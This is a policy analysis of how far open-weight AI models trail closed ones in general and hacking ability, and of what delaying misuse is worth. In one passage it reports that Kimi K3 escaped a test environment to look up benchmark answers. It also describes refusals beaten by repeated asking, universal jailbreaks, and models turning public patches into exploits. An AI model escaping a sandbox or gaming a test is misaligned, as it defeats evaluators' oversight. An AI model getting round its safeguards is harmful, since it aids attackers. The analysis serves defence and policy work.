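By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The average lag over time is therefore longer than the lag at release. If a new open leader arrives every 90 days and is 60 days behind on arrival, the lag climbs from 60 to 150 days before each new release and averages 105. A capability that one open model just misses becomes downloadable only with the next, about 150 days after the capability first appeared.

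The choice of test matters at least as much. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, 71 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated it equal to the best closed model of the time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* used different tests and found that open models did not match GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024, until DeepSeek published V3 that December.

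Open models also tend to lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of roughly four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. A criminal's task resembles a private test, since no developer has tuned a model for it, so the longer gap may better reflect real use.

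Labs often have stronger models than the ones they sell, and published estimates of the lag between closed and open models leave most of these out. The true gap between the best existing models and those anyone can download is therefore longer than the estimates suggest. But a hacker willing to open a false account can use a closed model on the day it goes on sale. For him, the published lag measures how much longer he would wait for a comparable model that nobody can switch off.

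Test results also depend on *elicitation*, the work testers do to draw out what a model can do. They choose its instructions and tools, decide how many attempts it gets, and sometimes retrain it. AISI made no special effort to do this with the open models it tested, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly. That makes the lag look longer, whereas tuning models for public tests makes it look shorter.

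### What the measurements found

| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
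| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Epoch's general figures come from its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. The first average was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and at times the gap closed completely. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch took the best open model available on each day and found the last date when the leading closed model was not better by a statistically significant margin. This rule is generous to open models, and the average would have been six months instead of four if Epoch had required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one. Epoch also changed its method between the two estimates, so the rise to four months is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

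One of AISI's two kinds of hacking test consists of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Their difficulty ranges from the level of a data analyst with no hacking experience to that of a specialist with ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

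The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines with no active defenders. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it was unable to complete that step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

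The open models were cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. Repeated runs help when success is partly luck, but not when the model always gets stuck at the same point.

Other testers got different results for GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones. These findings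 are compatible because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack.

AISI measured the lag of four to seven months before open models had matched two of the largest jumps it had seen in AI hacking ability, made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI says it can't predict from this result whether open models will repeat those jumps. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed the best open model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. That puts GLM-5.3 at about the level closed models had reached by mid-April at the latest, so by October open models had at most just matched the two jumps.

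Open models have already caught up in general ability with the models that the Commerce Department restricted in June. On 1 December, Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, matched Claude Fable 5's level in Raschka's comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed that level by 4 November, less than five months after the Commerce letter. These comparisons measure general ability, but the letter's concern was hacking, where open models seem to lag by longer.

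Raschka's figures also help show how much the lag depends on Chinese developers. On 3 December, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind and the best American one was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights and nothing else had changed, the best downloadable model would have been about three months further behind. Other things probably would have changed, though, because open developers learn from each other's releases.

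Some downloadable models, including Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are too large to run on a home computer. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Misusers who want to avoid the cloud therefore wait longer for the same capabilities, but probably not much more than a year.

### What publication makes permanent

Moonshot was due to release the weights for Kimi K3 at the end of July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model drew scrutiny in August after it broke out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can correct such a fault in its own service and in later models, but not in the copies other people hold.

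Refusals trained into a model remain in its weights until someone removes them by retraining, but AISI had little need to do that. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, mostly when the task was to work out how a program functions from its compiled code, and the testers got past these refusals by asking a few more times. If a model refuses a request 70 percent of the time and each try is independent, the chance that it refuses ten times in a row is under 3 percent. On a closed service, the provider could see those ten attempts and close the account.

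The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model attempted all of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Claude, a closed model, may therefore have been months ahead in ability but still less useful to an unskilled criminal, who would first have had to get past its refusals.

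That advantage depends on the closed model's refusals working. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of *universal jailbreaks*, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed lab can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, so misusers have to keep finding new ones, while a user has to strip the refusals from an open model only once.

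### Developers who chose to hold something back

Although no American duty covers Moonshot, the company weakened one of its models before publishing it. During training, it noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

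Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program with the usual protections switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
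| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, so most of the new hacking ability seems to have come from general training in programming. Filtering data can apparently make an open model that programs well somewhat worse at hacking, but not bad at it. The removal doesn't seem to have hurt the model's programming much, since the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a leading test of programming agents.

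DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash limits the public benefit of Moonshot's restraint, because a criminal choosing among open models by Moonshot's figures would take it instead. The restraint therefore lowered the best downloadable score from 90.5 percent to 85.7, about half as much as it lowered the score of Moonshot's own model. The reduction would have been larger if DeepSeek had shown the same restraint. Someone with enough chips could also train the hacking skill back into Moonshot's model, though for a model of this size that is probably beyond most criminal groups.

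Moonshot's reason for its decision matters more than the 9.5 points. It doesn't want open weights to push the limit of hacking ability, and it says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If a compliant lab keeps a new hacking ability from the public for six months, a developer that follows this principle has to wait too. Duties on compliant labs could then slow open release without binding open developers, as long as the closed labs stay ahead and companies like Moonshot keep their word.

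Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights to complete safety work, Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Epoch was ranking it as an open-weight model by 16 October, so the delay lasted nine weeks at most. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can read the code and work out the flaw while users are still exposed. The safety work did not remove GLM-5.3's ability to write these attacks. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the previous model, GLM-5.2.

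Developers outside the rules sometimes hold back, but each decides when and how much. Government pressure may also have influenced them. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of copying an American model and using banned chips, and by October Beijing was considering limits on advanced models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the restraint came from concern about misuse rather than government pressure.

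### Exemptions for open weights

Governments have mostly left open weights out of their controls. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to send most countries the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The rule exempted open weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Commerce withdrew it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

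The second exemption makes sense, because guarding a model is pointless when anyone can download a better one. But it would have let any developer in the world loosen an American rule by publishing a stronger model. California's legislators did the opposite by telling labs to ignore information already available from other AI models.

According to The Next Web, the voluntary US review of models before release also omits open models so far. A lab may therefore hold back a closed model for weeks while officials test it, but a company that publishes its weights faces no comparable wait. Amazon, which published the strongest American open-weight model, was not among the six companies that signed the White House accord. Freely published software generally falls outside American export rules, so a company could avoid a licence requirement like the one in Anthropic's June letter by giving its model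 away to everyone, including the people the letter was meant to stop.

China's draft export list of October 2026 goes further than any American measure in force. It covers 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, and would restrict putting certain models on machines abroad but not access through websites and apps. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Even a simplified licence would give officials in Beijing a chance to refuse an export, which officials in Washington lack. Chinese officials might not use it against dangerous capabilities. Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's existing AI rules aim more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

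### What open developers still need from others

Duties on compliant labs can slow an independent developer only if the developer depends on something those labs control. The developer's main inputs are other models' answers, research methods and chips.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Graphistry's researchers suggested to Axios that GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Toner gives distillation less weight, considering it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up.

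Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, launched less than six months earlier, took about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, although it calls this figure speculative. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's general index, 148 and 150, so Moonshot got a similar result with about an eleventh of the computing. The long-run trend is for better methods to halve the computing needed every eight months. Six months of progress at that rate would account for a factor of only about 1.7, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

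That leaves a factor of about seven. Distillation could explain part of it, since copied answers save computing that the teacher's developer has already done. Some of the rest may come from tuning for public tests, from methods that improved faster than the old trend, or from errors in the estimates. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from each, so distillation could matter a great deal, but the estimates don't establish that it does.

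They also show how little computing a strong open model can need. The figure for Kimi K2.5 is about a seventeenth of the threshold in California's act, so the act would not have covered the model even if Moonshot had trained it in California.

Two of the strongest open releases of 2026 improved entirely through *post-training*, the phase in which a developer refines a model already trained on a large body of text. According to Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing used for post-training.

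This strengthens the case for customer checks, because distilled answers are most useful in post-training, which produced these gains. But a developer can also do post-training without a teacher model, by having the model attempt tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as the many available in programming, though this takes more chips. Anyone with a published base model can therefore keep improving it without the huge expense of pre-training. Cutting off distilled answers would make the next open model more expensive and probably delay it, but would not prevent it.

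Duties on labs have much less effect on the spread of methods. In September 2024, OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and kept the training recipe and full reasoning secret. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek released a model that matched it, DeepSeek-R1, 130 days later. Knowing that an approach works saves a competitor much of the search, and no security measure can hide that it works from people who use the product. DeepSeek then published its own method, so later developers did not have to rediscover it.

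Chips are the input that open developers can least easily replace. They are roughly comparable to the unfinished parts used in home-made guns, which regulators reached only when they extended the rules to cover parts. Duties on chips fall on chip makers and cloud companies rather than labs, so a government could slow independent development by restricting chips even if every lab's security were poor. Post-training a model without a stronger model's answers to learn from takes more computing, so limits on chips should also make it harder for developers to replace the answers that labs withhold through customer checks.

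Whether companies keep giving away their best models also depends on money. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term path of open models is "more of an economics question" than one of ability. He also expects closed labs to pull ahead where they can train on feedback from their users, which developers don't get from people who download their models. Alibaba already sells some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an interface. If Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, criminals would wait longer for a strong model they could download, even if no government tightened its rules.

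## What a partial or temporary reduction is worth

None of the duties closes a route completely, and there is no evidence from guns or AI that a better-drafted duty would. The value of narrowing or slowing a route depends on how long it delays a non-compliant actor from getting the capability, and on whether anyone uses that time.

### How much later the capability arrives

We can also use Commey's model of the fastest route to see what happens when duties slow several routes at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a new hacking ability exists only in one lab's closed model. Thieves obtain the weights and spread them at a rate of 0.05 a month, and outside developers publish an equally good open model at a rate of 0.20 a month. The expected wait until the ability spreads by either route is then $1/(0.05+0.20) = 4$ months.

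| What the duties achieve | Combined monthly rate | Expected wait | Chance that nobody outside has it after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 4 months | 22% |
| Theft ended | 0.20 | 5 months | 30% |
| Open catch-up halved | 0.15 | 6.7 months | 41% |
| Theft ended and catch-up halved | 0.10 | 10 months | 55% |

Perfect security against theft, which no lab has, adds one month. Halving the speed of the open developers adds 2.7 months. Doing both adds six months, rather than the 3.7 months the two would add separately, because each measure adds more once the other has removed the quicker alternative.

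The assumption of constant rates is the weakest part of this estimate. Strong open models come out fairly regularly, so their arrival is more predictable than a constant rate implies. If an equally capable open model always came out exactly five months later, the expected wait would be 4.4 months with theft at the same rate, and ending theft would add little more than two weeks. If open developers always needed ten months, ending theft would add about two months. The gains are therefore smaller than in the table, but security becomes more valuable as open developers fall further behind.

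The routes also affect each other. Distilled answers and stolen methods help outside developers catch up, so customer checks and research security could lower the larger of the two rates. The size of the effect depends on how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation, which is unsettled.

The rates differ between actors too. A state service might steal a model at a rate of 0.20 a month, in which case ending theft would lengthen its wait from 2.5 months to 5. A small gang cannot steal a model, and gains from a theft only if someone else passes the weights on.

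### One leak can supply everybody

When the Milwaukee shop changed what it sold, the flow of new trafficked guns to the city's criminals fell by 44 percent. Each gun that wasn't trafficked meant one fewer for someone to get, so the benefit was roughly proportional to the reduction. But if a single copy of a model file gets out, it can supply everyone who wants one.

Suppose a capability has ten independent opportunities to escape, each with a probability of 10 percent. The probability that it escapes at least once is 65 percent. If duties cut the probability for each opportunity by 44 percent, as in Milwaukee, from 10 percent to 5.6 percent, the overall probability falls to 44 percent. With thirty opportunities, the same cut lowers the overall probability from 96 percent to 82 percent. Lowering it to 44 percent would require cutting the probability for each opportunity by about 81 percent.

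It can therefore be better to remove some chances entirely than to shrink all of them. Removing twenty of the thirty would leave a 65 percent risk, compared with 82 percent after the across-the-board cut. In practice, this means keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer contractors access, and not leaving one careless lab outside a rule that binds the others.

These figures assume that whoever gets the weights shares them. If only one escape in ten spreads further, the thirty chances produce a 26 percent risk of general availability, and the 44 percent cut lowers it to 16 percent. The benefit is then nearly proportional to the cut, as in the gun case. This assumption fits a state service that keeps its theft secret better than a criminal who posts the file online.

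Someone who obtains a model's weights may also lack the means to run it. 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises an argument by Nathan Lambert that critics of open weights forget the computing power and tooling a model needs. The argument is fair for the largest models but weaker for GLM 5.3-flash, a model in the same Chinese family as GLM-5.3. According to jyn's *a year to fix security*, GLM 5.3-flash made cheap and dangerous hacking ability available to anyone.

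Epoch AI's experiments on the Firefox browser suggest how much tooling matters. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, put the computing for each successful attack at about $1,000, but the whole project cost more than $100,000, mostly for preparation, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment to practise in. That expense would deter an amateur, but only until someone else published a working set-up, since people can copy tools as easily as weights.

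### What defenders can do with the months

The clearest use of a delay so far is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the release let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also judge that the head start ended within six months, when GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to anyone who could download it. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic sells a competitor to GLM-5.3, but Ament and colleagues, who do not, also met no refusals from any provider when they had GLM-5.3 build attacks.

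Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until the developer has written a fix and the user has installed it, and installation is slow. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that in the telecom company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, the median time to patch a flaw fully had risen from 32 days to 43. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and the organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26 percent of these, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted attacks.

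Patches are delayed partly because security teams have to test them in case they crash something, and many require downtime, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains. The number of flaws also adds to the delay. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation faced about 50 percent more critical flaws than the year before, while its capacity to repair them stagnated. Such an organisation does not obviously benefit when a lab's partners find another 10,000 flaws.

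A published fix can even help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them without human help. Given 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to Axios, the longest of these took about 5.7 hours to build.

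By October a downloadable model could do some of this. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six Firefox versions, using only what was public when that version came out, and it succeeded every time. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a user's computer. For the most recent versions, the model had to combine a flaw whose fix had not yet reached users with another that nobody had published. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since fixed the unpublished flaw. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed.

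Criminals already move about this fast in some cases. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in a product called Marimo in under ten hours.

So the value of a delay depends on when defenders use it as well as how long it lasts. A fix released in May, when very few people had a model that could exploit the flaw, was fairly safe to install a month late, but the same fix released in October needed to reach users within a day or two. The best use of the early months is to fix old flaws while few attackers can work out exploits from the patches.

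After that, the problem returns with every release, and only delivering fixes faster helps. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to move them from test versions to public releases sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. This protects them less if a model can work out the bug from the code of the fix.

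Defenders may also need time to benefit from early access. Mozilla attributes its success partly to better models and partly to its own methods for steering them and filtering out false reports, which improved over several months. Defenders can reuse those methods when the next closed model gives them a new lead. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that in November Mozilla had begun sending out security updates after OpenAI's model found those flaws and suggested fixes.

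Different defenders gain different amounts from the same delay. Using Commey's formula for the chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute, and ignoring any later public release, the illustrative waits of four and ten months give these results:

| Average time defenders need | Chance they finish first, four-month wait | Chance they finish first, ten-month wait |
|---|---|---|
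| One month | 80% | 91% |
| Six months | 40% | 62.5% |
| Two years | 14% | 29% |

Defenders who need about six months to prepare gain the most from the delay, because six months falls between the two waits. Faster defenders would mostly have been ready without the delay, and slower ones mostly won't be ready even with it. Large software companies may be in the group that gains most, but a small hospital with one overworked IT manager probably isn't.

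Lambert has questioned whether the actual delay was worth much. In the early autumn he wrote that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", since GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month with little visible effect. By the end of October he was nervous about that judgment, as he explains in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that month, some in widely used software such as GitLab, had become known as "Black October". He still expects an expensive period of repairs more than a disaster, and he points out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit the right page.

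That last point is right, but his comparison with April has a problem. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent months repairing software using Mythos Preview. September may have been quiet partly because of that delay, so the quiet can't show that an April leak would have been harmless.

### Where repair takes years

Biological defences can't be updated weekly as software can, so delaying attackers' access to an ability removes a smaller share of the public's exposure. Suppose defenders start work on the day an ability first appears and need eight months to fix the software it threatens. If attackers get the ability after four months, the public is exposed for four months. If they get it after ten, the public is not exposed at all. If the defence is instead a set of new vaccines and the factories to make them, which takes five years, the same six-month delay shortens the exposure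 from 56 months to 50, or by about a ninth.

Six fewer months of exposure could still be worth a great deal, since a single successful attack with an engineered pathogen might kill more people than any cyberattack. But the duties would reduce the chance of catastrophe only slightly, and they probably would not keep the capabilities from non-compliant actors until the vaccines are ready.

This also assumes that the work starts promptly. If governments wait until the ability is public, a delay only moves the same period of exposure to a later date. Toner thinks the time to prepare for one biological threat has already begun. She cites OpenAI's statement, made when it released its Deep Research agent in early 2025, that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

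Restrictions on labs become much less effective once a capable model can be downloaded. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that an approach modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient.

However, someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and laboratory services, which can't be downloaded. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would restrict access to some of those materials. As with guns, stopping 44 percent of dangerous orders would stop roughly 44 percent of the people who depend on them, unless they try another supplier. Screening and stockpiles of protective equipment probably also take less time to set up than new vaccines, so a delay of several months might be long enough to complete a useful part of the work.

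### What the months cost

Different duties burden different people. When a lab guards its weights more closely, it pays for the security and its own researchers work more slowly, but customers hardly notice. When it screens customers, some honest ones are refused or have to prove who they are. When it withholds a model, only the people it chooses can use it, and most defenders are not among them. The complaint that restrictions disarm the wrong people is strongest in this last case.

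Withholding a model also continues to burden honest users after it stops keeping the capability from non-compliant actors. At the illustrative combined rate of 0.25 a month, withholding a model for a year keeps the capability from those actors for only 3.8 months on average. For the other eight months or so, anyone can use a substitute, and the restriction mainly keeps honest people from using the original. A lab that withholds a model should therefore review the decision whenever a comparable one becomes downloadable, instead of fixing a long period in advance.

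Slowing the open developers adds more months in the table than ending theft does, but it is also likely to harm honest users more. AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also lists their benefits. Users can run an open-weight model without sending data to its maker, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to weights.

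A reduction would also weaken competition. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small security team that lost the cheaper models would pay about 2.5 to 45 times as much for the same work, at least until the closed labs cut their prices, and those labs would have less reason to do so with fewer competitors.

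Holding a capability back permanently takes far more than delaying it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that AI creates risks of misuse, but uses nuclear weapons to show what extraordinary controls involve: an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. But a given AI capability becomes cheaper to reproduce every year, as Toner stressed, so each additional year of delay is harder to achieve than the last.

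That is a good argument against permanent controls but a much weaker one against the duties now in force, which are far less intrusive. In *Protecting society from AI misuse*, Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) argue that targeted limits on certain capabilities are warranted for some kinds of misuse. The limits could cover who has access to a model, what they may use it for, and which outputs a filter removes.

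The case for such limits is stronger in biology than in hacking. Few honest users need detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous, so refusing it does little harm, and biological defences develop slowly, which is a reason to keep refusing for longer. Far more honest users need help with attack code. For example, a company may have to build an attack to test whether a patch stops it.
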